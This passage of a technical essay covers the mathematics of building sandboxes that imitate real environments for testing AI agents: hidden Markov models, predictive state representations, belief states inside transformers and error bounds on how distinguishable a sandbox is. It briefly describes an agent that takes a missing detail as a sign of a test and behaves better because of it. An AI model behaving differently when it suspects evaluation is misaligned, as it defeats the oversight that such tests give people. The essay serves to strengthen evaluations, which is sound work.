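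It also follows that some valid quasi-HMMs have no equivalent finite HMM. If they all had one, a program could search in parallel for a string with negative probability and for an equivalent HMM, trying 1 state, then 2, and so on. One search would always succeed, so validity would be decidable. Denis and Esposito use a similar argument to prove that no computer-generated list of valid models with rational entries can cover all the distributions such models describe.

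The simplest solution is to forbid negative entries. Agarwal and Thakkar (2025), in *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost*, show that for non-negative models of finite strings, a program can decide in polynomial time whether the values form a probability distribution. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) proposes the same restriction and notes that it excludes some distributions. Another option is to keep the learned quasi-HMM and repair it while it runs. Zhao and Jaeger describe replacing any negative probability with a small positive one and rescaling the state. This is probably good enough for a sandbox if repairs are rare, which the builder can check by counting them in trial runs.

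### Quantum models

Zhao and Jaeger's own solution is a model that cannot produce a negative probability. It multiplies a vector by the string's matrices and takes the squared length of the result as the string's probability. If F(x) is the matrix for symbol x, the products F(x)ᵀF(x) must add up to the identity matrix over all symbols, so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1. A builder can check this finite condition directly, unlike validity for quasi-HMMs.

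One of their examples behaves like the probability clock, with different parameters, but has only two dimensions. Its start is (1, 0), and with c = cos 0.6 and s = sin 0.6 its matrices are

F(a) = [[0.6c, −s], [0.6s, c]] and F(b) = [[0.8, 0], [0, 0]].

The chance of another a begins at 0.36, rises to 0.56 and then to 0.99, and falls to 0.84. The equivalent quasi-HMM has three dimensions, and its matrix for a rotates two of them by about 1.1 radians. Zhao and Jaeger also found that randomly generated models of this type typically produce sources with no finite HMM, so the clock is less unusual than it looks.

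The condition on F(x) is a special case of the rule for quantum measurements. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) defines a quantum HMM as a quantum memory that emits a classical symbol at each step. A density matrix ρ, the standard description of an uncertain quantum state, replaces the state vector. On symbol x, ρ changes to the sum of KρK† over the matrices K assigned to x, where † denotes the conjugate transpose. The trace of this sum is the probability of x, and the products K†K for all symbols must sum to the identity.

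The density matrix of a quantum memory of dimension d contains at most d² independent real numbers, and each symbol changes them linearly. Every quantum HMM of dimension d is therefore a quasi-HMM of order at most d², so d must be at least the square root of the source's linear dimension. Riechers and Elliott give a source with linear dimension four that a single qubit, a quantum memory of dimension two, can produce. In another of their examples, the quantum model needs as many dimensions as the smallest HMM. They also show how to compare models of different kinds. For example, two quantum models of dimension at most d are equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to all strings of length 2d² − 1, which is seven symbols for single qubits.

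An ordinary computer gains little from the smaller quantum dimension, because it may still have to store all d² numbers. For a builder, the advantage of a quantum model is that it is guaranteed to be valid. But some valid quasi-HMMs have no finite quantum model. In 2009, Zhao and Jaeger did not know whether their squared-length models could cover all quasi-HMMs. Fanizza and colleagues have since shown that they cannot, by finding a source of linear dimension three that no finite quantum memory can produce.

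### What neural networks learn from such sources

A language model trained to predict the next symbol might learn the small linear description even when no finite HMM exists. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on three sources. The first has a three-state HMM. The second, the Bloch Walk, needs one qubit and has no finite HMM. The third is Fanizza and colleagues' source, which Riechers and colleagues call the Moon process.

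The Bloch Walk emits four symbols, 0 to 3, each a quarter of the time. With the parameters in the experiment, a 0 raises the chance that the next symbol is also 0 only from 0.25 to about 0.27.

Riechers and colleagues looked for one fixed linear map, plus a constant, from a trained network's internal activity to the state of the smallest model after the same symbols. They found a close fit for all three sources. The angles between pairs of fitted states matched the angles between the true states with an R² between 0.99 and 1. When they fitted the states of a classical approximation that keeps only the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Untrained networks gave poor fits, so the structure came from training.

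Despite the word "quantum", the networks run on ordinary hardware. The state they track is a short list of real numbers, which Riechers and colleagues say the networks represent only up to machine precision. The comparison with the three-symbol approximation is somewhat unfair, because that approximation has a few sharply separated states and would match any smoothly varying state poorly. A good linear fit shows that the small state is present in the network's activity, but the network may store other things too.

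Still, the experiment makes it plausible that an agent built on a neural network could learn to follow a source like the probability clock without any finite HMM of it. A builder who replaces such a source with a crude HMM should therefore not expect the agent to miss the difference just because the exact source has no finite HMM. The builder has to rely on a small d, which limits how well any agent can tell the two apart. For the clock, an HMM with 21 states makes d small enough in a test of ordinary length.

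## A two-state source that takes infinitely many states to predict

The probability clock is hard to produce with an HMM. Other sources are easy to produce but hard to predict, and one of the simplest has only two hidden states.

Suppose a sandbox has to imitate the log of a machine with one part that wears out. Every hour the machine logs a 1 or a 0. In state A the part is sound and the machine always logs a 1, but with probability 1/2 the part wears out during the hour, which puts the machine in state B. In state B the machine either logs a 1 and stays there, or replaces the part, logs a 0 and returns to A, with probability 1/2 each. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, call this the simple nonunifilar source, though they swap the two symbols. A machine is unifilar if its current state and the next symbol always determine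 its next state. This machine is not unifilar, because in state A it logs a 1 whether or not the part wears out.

A 0 always leaves the machine in state A, so nothing before the last 0 matters. Now let n 1s follow. The machine can still be in A in only one way, by staying there n times, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. It can be in B in n ways, one for each hour in which the part could have worn out, and each of these also has probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that it is in B is therefore n/(n + 1). Half of that is the chance that the next symbol is a 0:

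P(0 after n 1s) = n/(2n + 2).

| 1s since the last 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of state B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.833 |
| Chance that a 0 comes next | 0 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.417 |
| Share of hours with this count | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

The chance of a 0 rises towards 1/2 without ever reaching it and is different for every count, so an observer who wants the exact chance must distinguish every count. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) points out that the observer knows exactly which state the machine is in after a 0, but becomes uncertain again after the next 1.

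### Predictive states

Two pasts belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for all futures. For the log, these are pasts that end in the same number of 1s, so there are infinitely many states. Crutchfield and Young introduced the idea in 1989, and researchers in their field usually call these states "causal states". The machine that moves among them is the epsilon-machine. For the log, it goes from state n to state n + 1 after a 1 and back to state 0 after a 0. It is unifilar, so an observer can always work out its state from the symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that no machine predicts equally well with fewer states.

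The statistical complexity is the entropy of the predictive states, which is the average number of bits needed to record the current state. The machine spends a fraction (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² of its time at count n, so its statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) reports the same figure. As with the probability clock, recording the count takes few bits on average because long runs are rare.

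Most of this record hardly improves the predictions. An observer with no memory has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about each symbol. Knowing the last symbol reduces this to 0.689 bits, and knowing the full count reduces it only to 0.678.

Marzen and Crutchfield found that sources of this type, in which every 0 erases the past, have finitely many predictive states in only two cases. Either the runs of 1s have a maximum length, or the probabilities of long runs eventually shrink by a constant factor over some fixed number of steps. Here a run of n 1s has probability n/2ⁿ⁺¹, so runs have no maximum length, and the n in the numerator keeps the probabilities from ever shrinking by a constant factor. In *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), Jurgens and Crutchfield find that HMMs normally have infinitely many predictive states, and can have uncountably many. They also measure how fast the memory grows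 as the observer distinguishes the states more finely.

The observation statistics determine a finite epsilon-machine up to the names of its states, as *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) explains. This is an advantage over HMMs, since several different chains could produce the mail server's log.

### Producing the log takes less memory than predicting it

A sandbox can generate the log without having to predict it, by tossing the coins itself and storing whether it is in A or B, which takes one bit. No smaller HMM exists, because the Hankel matrix has rank two. The epsilon-machine instead measures how much an ideal observer has to track, which can be much more.

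The model with the fewest states does not always need the least memory, though. *Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models* (2011) follows Löhr in defining the generative complexity of a process as the lowest state entropy among HMMs that produce it. For the log, this is at most 1 bit. An extra state can save memory even for a single lamp that switches between on and off with probability 0.45 at each step. Its epsilon-machine uses 1 bit to record whether the lamp is on. Löhr noticed that such a lamp behaves as if it showed a fresh coin flip 90% of the time and repeated itself the other 10%. His generator has one state for "flip a coin" and two rarely used states for "on next" and "off next".

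Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, found the generator with the lowest entropy for every two-symbol Markov chain. For this lamp, that generator has two states: one is in use 10/11 of the time and turns the lamp on with probability 0.45, and the other always turns it on.

| Machine for one lamp | States | State entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
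| Epsilon-machine | 2 | 1 |
| Löhr's generator | 3 | 0.57 |
| Generator with the lowest entropy | 2 | 0.44 |

These savings are averages over many copies. A sandbox with one lamp still needs a whole bit to store either of the two-state machines.

Evaluators may also want a sandbox to continue a real log. If the log ends with n 1s, the sandbox can pick state B with probability n/(n + 1) and state A otherwise, then run the two-state machine from there. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) shows how much memory such a hidden state can save compared with a generator whose visible output determines its state, such as a recurrent language model that feeds its own samples back in. The result covers two-state HMMs in which every probability is positive and the two states differ in both their output and transition probabilities. To produce T symbols with a total error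 of at most ε, a generator whose output determines its state needs memory of order log(T/ε) bits, while with a private hidden state, order log(1/ε) bits is enough for any T.

The reason is that a generator with K states has at most K different next-symbol distributions, so it makes a small error at almost every symbol, and the errors add up. The private-state generator uses its approximate belief only once, to pick the hidden state, and then runs the true dynamics.

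The theorem doesn't cover the log, because state A never emits a 0, but errors in approximating the log add up in the same way. If a sandbox stops counting 1s at 10, much as the HMM for the probability clock stopped at 20, d could be as high as 0.22 over 10,000 symbols. Stopping at 20 lowers this limit to about 0.0001. The two-state generator is exact for any length and takes less memory than either counter.

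### A lower bound from mutual information

The mutual information between past and future is the average number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. Specialists call it the excess entropy. It puts a floor under the size of every generator. As in the rank argument, the past affects the future only through the hidden state, so it cannot be more informative about the future than the state is. The state, in turn, cannot share more information than its own entropy, and k states have an entropy of at most log₂ k. In symbols,

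I(past; future) ≤ I(state; future) ≤ H(state) ≤ log₂ k.

For the log, the only thing in the past that matters is the number n of 1s since the last 0. The only thing in the future that depends on it is the number m of 1s before the next 0. By Marzen and Crutchfield's formula the two occur together with probability (n + m)/2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁺³. Each count alone has an entropy of 2.7115 bits and the pair has 5.2757, so the mutual information is

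2 × 2.7115 − 5.2757 ≈ 0.147 bits.

The generator must therefore have at least 2^0.147, or about 1.11 states, which rounds up to two. This is the correct number, but any dependence between past and future would have ruled out a single state. The bound of 0.147 bits is about a seventh of what the two-state generator stores.

The smallest HMM can be much larger than the bound requires. In the wall of thirty lamps that each switch with probability 1/10, past and future share 15.9 bits, so the bound requires about 62,000 states, while the smallest HMM has more than a billion. If the lamps switch with probability 0.45 instead, the shared information falls to 0.22 bits and the bound requires only two states, but the smallest HMM stays the same size. Mutual information measures how strongly the hidden state affects what comes later, and many states can each have a faint effect.

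It is also hard to estimate from data. Marzen and Crutchfield note that the number of typical strings grows exponentially with their length. The log has nearly two trillion typical strings of 60 symbols. If a builder collects 1,000 pairs of pasts and futures of that length, probably no two pasts will be the same, so each past will seem to determine its future. The raw frequencies then give an estimate of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, just as they would for a fair coin, and the builder concludes that the sandbox needs 1,000 states.

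Short strings are much safer. One symbol on each side of the cut already accounts for 0.123 of the log's 0.147 bits, and shortening the strings can only lower the true value, so the bound stays valid. Marzen and Crutchfield recommend fitting a fully predictive model and calculating the information from it. The two-state generator is unsuitable for this because averaging the next symbol's uncertainty over its two states gives 0.5 bits instead of 0.678. That average treats the machine's state as known, and an observer doesn't know it. But a builder with a good predictive model can already run it as a simulator, and the bound then only limits how much smaller another simulator could be.

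### Beliefs inside transformers

Like the observer, an agent built on a language model sees symbols but not hidden states. Its best summary of the past is a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After n 1s in the log, the belief is 1/(n + 1) for A and n/(n + 1) for B. Several experiments have looked for such beliefs inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

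In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol from a source called Mess3. The source has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol 85% of the time. The possible beliefs about the current hidden state, plotted in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever finer scales. Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map, or probe, from the network's final 64 activations to the correct beliefs. The probe's output reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come merely from fitting the probe to fractal data.

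A second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about its state give the same chances for the next symbol but different chances for later ones. Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched differences in next-symbol chances with an R² of only 0.31. An agent may therefore carry information that isn't visible in its next prediction, so a sandbox that matches only next-symbol frequencies could fail later in a run.

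For this second source, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from the last one. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that even a perfectly trained network can predict every next symbol correctly without its final layer containing the full belief.

Updating a belief is a step-by-step calculation, but a transformer processes all earlier symbols in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found how small networks handle this on Mess3. The attention layer adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. This produces a different fractal, which the next part of the network reshapes into approximately the right one. The approximation may never become exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure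 and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the error in the beliefs kept falling. In a single run ten times longer still, the error rose and then began to level off.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned the belief or uses it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained 15 transformers on sources with four hidden states. Probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but they worked about as well on untrained networks. The last four symbols alone predicted the beliefs as well or better. These results are plausible for sources where recent symbols largely determine the belief, because even a random network passes those symbols along. X also stopped training once the predictions were nearly optimal, and finer detail might have formed with more training.

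The best way to test whether the network uses its beliefs is to change a belief inside it and see whether the predictions change correctly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the original Mess3 network. Changes along the directions found by an ordinary probe had almost no effect on the predictions, which missed their targets by a mean squared error of 0.21. The probe had relied on directions in which the activations hardly vary. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded the beliefs less accurately, but steering with it reduced the error to 0.002. So the network does use its beliefs, but the ordinary probe, which the 2024 experiment also used, mostly finds the wrong directions.

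Real environments have many parts, and a joint belief about all of them would be huge. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent sources at once and merged their outputs into single symbols. Three were Mess3 sources and two were the Bloch Walk from Riechers and colleagues' experiment. A joint belief needs 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. About 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, and wider networks with room for the joint belief also represented the beliefs separately. When random noise linked the five beliefs, the networks still represented them separately at first, even though this made their predictions worse. With heavier noise, they gradually used more dimensions. A network could therefore track thirty lamps without storing a billion numbers, but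 it may learn weak links between parts of its environment late or not at all.

The evidence from natural language is weaker. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe could read beliefs about a three-state HMM from pretrained OLMo-2-1B, but replacing the model's activations did not change its predictions as it should have. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid an eight-state chain in ordinary prose by nudging the language model that wrote it, at each word, in one of eight directions. A 110-million-parameter network trained from scratch on this text tracked the hidden state with an R² of 0.49 and identified it correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew the whole mechanism. A control network, trained on text whose state jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbour, reached 52%. Most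 of the tracking therefore came from recognising the eight styles of text, and only a small part from knowing how the hidden state moves.

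## A disk the agent can write to: counting states when the agent acts

In the earlier cases, the agent mostly received observations. An agent in a real test also edits files, sends messages and runs commands, and the sandbox has to respond correctly to all of them. In the heated room, the response to one pulse was enough to predict every other response, but only because the room was linear.

Once the agent acts, the probabilities of its observations depend on what it does. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) therefore describes an environment by the probability of each string of observations given the string of actions. The probability of a whole run is this number multiplied by the probabilities with which the agent's policy chooses those actions. The policy depends only on the history, so its factor is the same in the world and in the sandbox. A sandbox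 that has the right probabilities for every string of actions therefore matches the world under every policy.

### Histories as rows, tests as columns

In this theory, a test is a sequence of actions with a predicted observation for each, such as "read the disk and get 01". Its probability after a given history is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, collect these probabilities in the system-dynamics matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every test. If only one action is possible, this is the Hankel matrix from the earlier sections with each row divided by the probability of its past. The rank of the system-dynamics matrix is again the linear dimension.

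The counterpart of an HMM is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which state transitions and observations depend on the agent's action as well as the current hidden state. The rank argument for HMMs also applies here, so a POMDP with k hidden states gives a matrix of rank at most k.

A predictive state representation (PSR) is the counterpart of a quasi-HMM. If the matrix has rank r, it has r linearly independent columns, and the tests that belong to them are the core tests. The state of the PSR is the list of their probabilities after the present history. The probability of any other test is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers on this list. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of a core test q is

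p(q | h, then ao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h),

and both numbers on the right are weighted sums of the old list. Littman and colleagues give an algorithm that finds core tests for a known POMDP in polynomial time. It lengthens tests by one step at a time and keeps those that are linearly independent of the tests it already has.

The weights may be negative, so PSRs can represent more environments than finite POMDPs can. Jaeger's probability clock, treated as an environment with a single action, has a PSR with three core tests but no finite POMDP.

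Actions also make the state harder to measure. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a machine moves at random from its start to one of three states, and the agent sees which one. The machine then returns to the start, and on the way back action a shows only whether it was in state 1, while action b shows only whether it was in state 2. Neither action alone distinguishes all three states, and a longer sequence of actions doesn't help because the machine is back at its start after one step. Jaeger's earlier kind of model, whose tests must all use the same sequence of actions, cannot represent this machine at any size.

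### The disk

Suppose the agent can write any string of n bits to a disk and read it back later. For n = 2, one corner of the system-dynamics matrix is:

| History | Read, get 00 | Read, get 01 | Read, get 10 | Read, get 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrote 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrote 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wrote 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wrote 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is an identity matrix with 2ⁿ linearly independent rows for n bits, so every POMDP or PSR that reproduces the disk exactly has order at least 2ⁿ. A machine with one state for each possible content of the disk has exactly that order. A one-kilobyte file (8,192 bits) needs about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

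Simulating the n-bit disk takes only n bits of memory, and no design can use fewer. After the agent writes 01, every internal state the sandbox might be in must return 01 when read, and the same holds for 10, so two different contents can never share an internal state.

Allowing a small error hardly reduces the memory the sandbox needs. Suppose the sandbox has m < n bits of memory, and the agent writes n random bits and reads them all back. The sandbox returns the right string with probability at most 2^(m−n), while the real disk always does. The total variation distance d is therefore at least 1 − 2^(m−n), which is 0.5 with one bit missing and 0.999 with ten bits missing. An agent that reads back a single bit, chosen at random, would notice much less. If the sandbox keeps 99% of the bits and guesses the rest at random, this agent gets a wrong bit with probability 0.005.

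The disk needs many states because the agent can write to it. A read-only disk with known contents needs one state, whatever its size, because the same read always returns the same data (though the program still has to contain that data). A time limit also reduces how much the sandbox must store for a writable disk. If the agent can send at most a megabyte of commands during a test, a sandbox that stores all of them needs only a megabyte for the agent's changes, even if the disk appears to be a terabyte drive.

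The average memory in use depends on what the agent writes. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, by Barnett and Crutchfield, extends the epsilon-machine to processes with inputs. Two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. The machine that moves among these states is the epsilon-transducer. For any given input process, the transducer's state entropy is the lowest among models that predict equally well from the history.

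In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, the output is always the previous input, so the system works like a one-bit disk that the agent reads and overwrites at every step. Its state entropy is 1 bit if the inputs are fair coin flips and zero if the input is always the same. To get a measure that doesn't depend on the input, Barnett and Crutchfield use the largest state entropy that any input process can produce, which is 1 bit here.

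Linear dimension is a poor measure of a disk's size. Each one-bit cell has linear dimension two, but n cells together have dimension 2ⁿ, because one test can read them all. This is a counterexample to Littman and colleagues' expectation that the linear PSR of an environment made of separate parts would grow only in proportion to the number and size of the parts. Singh and colleagues report a similar result for a k-bit register in which the agent sees only the leftmost bit and can flip that bit or rotate the register either way. A POMDP needs 2ᵏ states and a linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests, but k + 1 core tests are enough if the model may calculate other probabilities from them using any function.

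### A noisy example

Unlike the disk, Littman and colleagues' float-reset problem involves chance, but it is still small enough to work by hand. The system has five positions in a row and starts at the far right. The action "float" moves it one position left or right with equal probability, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The agent always observes 0 after this action. The action "reset" returns the system to the far right, and the agent observes 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise.

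| Floats since the last reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reset shows 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The chance falls after every second float and approaches 0.2. A linear PSR needs five core tests: reset now and get 1, or float one, two, three or four times first and then reset and get 1. Call their probabilities p₁ to p₅. After a reset they are the first five numbers in the table. After a float each number moves one place to the left, and the new fifth number is

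0.0625·p₁ − 0.0625·p₂ − 0.75·p₃ + 0.75·p₄ + p₅.

From the starting list this gives 0.3125, as expected. The rank is five, so the smallest possible POMDP has five hidden positions. An observer who wants the exact probabilities must distinguish every number of floats and therefore needs infinitely many predictive states.

All of this assumes the agent mixes the two actions freely. An agent that only floats always sees zero, so one state is enough. If the agent never floats more than twice in a row, the only probabilities it encounters are 1 and 0.5, and a two-state machine can produce both.

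### When nothing is random

Many services in a sandbox always give the same replies to the same commands. Two histories of such a service are equivalent if every further sequence of commands gets the same replies after both. The smallest machine that reproduces the service has one state for each class of equivalent histories. The Myhill–Nerode theorem proves this for machines that accept or reject strings, and the same reasoning works for machines that give replies. A machine that uses chance can't have fewer states, because, as with the disk, any hidden state it could be in after a history must give the correct replies to further commands with certainty.

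If the builder already has a deterministic simulator with finitely many states, it is easy to reduce it to the smallest one:

1. Remove states that no sequence of commands can reach.
2. Put states in the same group if they give the same immediate reply to every command.
3. Split any group whose members move to different groups on the same command, and repeat until nothing splits.
4. Merge each group into one state.

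Suppose a simulator of a one-bit disk also records whether the agent has written an even or an odd number of times, which makes four states. The agent can tell a stored 0 from a stored 1 by reading the disk. No command reveals whether the number of writes is even or odd, so states that differ only in that respect can be merged, leaving two. If the builder added a command that displays the parity, the simulator would need all four.

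The procedure is fast because it never has to undo a split. It separates two states only when some sequence of commands gets different replies from them. A simulator with k states needs at most k − 1 rounds of splitting. Finding the smallest positive realization, by contrast, required solving a system of polynomial equations.

Even when nothing is random, the number of states can far exceed the linear dimension. Suppose that reading any one bit of an n-bit disk sets the whole disk to zero. The 2ⁿ possible contents give different replies, so a POMDP needs 2ⁿ states. But the agent can check only one bit before the contents disappear. The row for any content is therefore the row for a blank disk plus a fixed correction for each bit that is 1, so the rank is n + 1. For a kilobyte file, a PSR has 8,193 dimensions and a POMDP has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, though both still need 8,192 bits to record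 the contents.

### A safe with a six-digit code

Suppose the real environment contains a safe with a six-digit code, and the builder leaves out the lock's mechanism, so that every code fails in the sandbox. An agent that guesses at random notices the difference with probability one in a million per guess. An agent that knows the code notices it at once. With one guess per second, an eight-hour test allows 28,800 guesses, and d is:

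| Agent | 1 guess | 28,800 guesses | 1,000,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random, with repeats | 0.000001 | 0.0284 | 0.632 |
| Tries each code once, in random order | 0.000001 | 0.0288 | 1 |
| Knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A figure for d is therefore meaningful only once the test designer has fixed a class of policies and a time limit. The number to report is the largest d that any policy in the class produces over runs of that length. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives this as the strictest of several definitions of a good simulator. It points out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which an adversary can learn to visit repeatedly.

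If the designer chooses the class of all policies, the largest d is 1 from the first guess, because that class includes the policy that types the right code first, even if no agent could know the code. The designer can exclude this policy by assuming that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the code, as if someone had drawn the code at random after choosing the agent. This assumption about the agent fails if it finds the code in an email or remembers the code from its training data.

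If a sandbox exactly matches the world for one policy that gives every action a positive probability at every step, it matches for all policies, because the policy's factor can be divided out. An approximate match guarantees much less. With A possible actions and T steps, a uniformly random policy takes any given sequence of actions with probability 1/Aᵀ, so d for another policy can be up to Aᵀ times larger. The safe reaches this limit with a single guess, where d rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1.

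A builder who checks the sandbox against logs faces this problem in practice, because the logs come from human users or earlier agents that behaved differently from the agent under test. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with a separate term for the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data.

### How errors grow over a test

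Suppose that after every history and every action, the sandbox's next observation has distance at most δ from the real one. The overlap between two distributions is the probability they have in common, which equals 1 − d. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap. Their proof is about the state at one moment, but the same steps work for whole histories. After T steps, under any policy,

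d ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ.

For δ = 0.001 the two bounds are:

| Steps | 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ | Tδ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00996 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 10 |

The first bound can't be improved. If the real server never fails and the sandbox's server fails permanently with probability δ at each step, d is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ. To keep d below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the builder needs a δ of at most about 0.00001.

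The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives a similar bound for an agent's total score. If each step scores between 0 and 1 and the sandbox scores correctly, Lobel and Parr's version limits the error in the expected total over H steps to

H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ.

While δH is small, the limit is roughly δH²/2, so a test twice as long can have four times the error. With δ = 0.001, the limit is 4.8 points out of a possible 100 and 368 out of a possible 1,000. The older version gives about 5 and 500, and over 10,000 steps it gives about 50,000, five times the highest possible total.

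Neither version helps with the safe, because δ is 1 for the right code. A bound for a single policy can instead use the sum of the expected errors at each step, averaged over the histories and actions the policy reaches in the real environment. For the random guesser this gives T × 10⁻⁶, which is close to the true figure when T is well below a million.

### Deciding what to leave out

A builder can apply the same bound to a proposed summary of the history. In *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) define an information state as a summary that is enough to predict the next observation and the expected reward, and that can be updated from the latest action and observation alone. They prove that an agent loses only a bounded amount of reward if it plans with an approximate information state, which meets these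 conditions with some error. A sandbox can use the summary as its state. If its predictions of the next observation are always within δ, d is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

This approach starts from inputs and outputs without assuming any hidden states, and a program can learn the summary from data. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a version for a builder who knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. But the summary can depend only on what the agent has done and seen, so in the float-reset problem an exact summary needs infinitely many states, while a generator needs only five.

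Another approach starts with a detailed simulator and merges similar states. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, explain that repeated splitting finds these groups in a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. But the probabilities must agree exactly, so a tiny error in an estimate can prevent two states from being merged.

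Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance D between states:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c₁·|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c₂·K(s, s′, a) ].

Here r is the reward, and c₁ and c₂ are positive weights that add up to at most 1. K compares the two states' distributions over next states. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states, and K is the smallest possible total when each amount moved from u to v is multiplied by D(u, v). Because D appears on both sides, a program starts with D = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. D is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

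For example, suppose two server states have the same reward and differ only in their chance of crashing at the next step, 10% in one and 10.1% in the other. A crashed server earns 0 forever and a running one earns 1 forever. With c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99, the distance between crashed and running is 1, so the distance between the original two states is 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Bisimulation treats the original two as different states, but a builder who tolerates distances up to 0.01 would merge them.

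This distance compares rewards, but an agent reacts to observations. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static matches the observations poorly, but they call it perfect for their purposes because every policy earns the same reward in both. That holds only for policies that ignore the static. If an agent takes the missing static as a sign of a test and behaves better because of it, the simulator won't reveal how the agent behaves outside the test. A sandbox builder should therefore use differences in observations in the formula for D, at least for anything the agent might react to.

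The builder can also search for the policy that exposes the most error in the sandbox. Dann and colleagues prove that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with an estimate of the simulator's error at each step as the reward. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, their method reduced prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A policy trained this way would probably miss the safe unless the builder gave it the code, because it gets no reward until it types the right one.

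## A large random world generated on request

A builder can also decide later what to include. The sandbox starts almost empty, generates each part of the world when the agent first looks at it, and records what it generated so that later answers agree with earlier ones. This can work even for a world far too large to build in advance.

Suppose the agent can consult a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Each entry is a random bit that never changes, and the agent reads one by giving its 100-bit address. The table contains about 1.27 × 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers could store. Without a time limit, an exact sandbox would need to store every bit, because the agent could read the whole table and then read it again, as with the disk. A test with 1,000 queries needs only about 13 kilobytes.

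### The transcript bound

The transcript, which lists everything the agent has done and observed so far, is a sufficient state for the sandbox whatever the world contains. If there are N ≥ 2 possible action-observation pairs, storing the transcript during a test of T steps takes at most T·log₂ N bits.

When the agent takes action a after transcript h, the sandbox draws an observation o with probability P(o | h, a), the chance that o would have in the real world at that point. It shows o to the agent and adds the pair to the transcript. To see that the match is exact, write the probability of a string of observations as a product:

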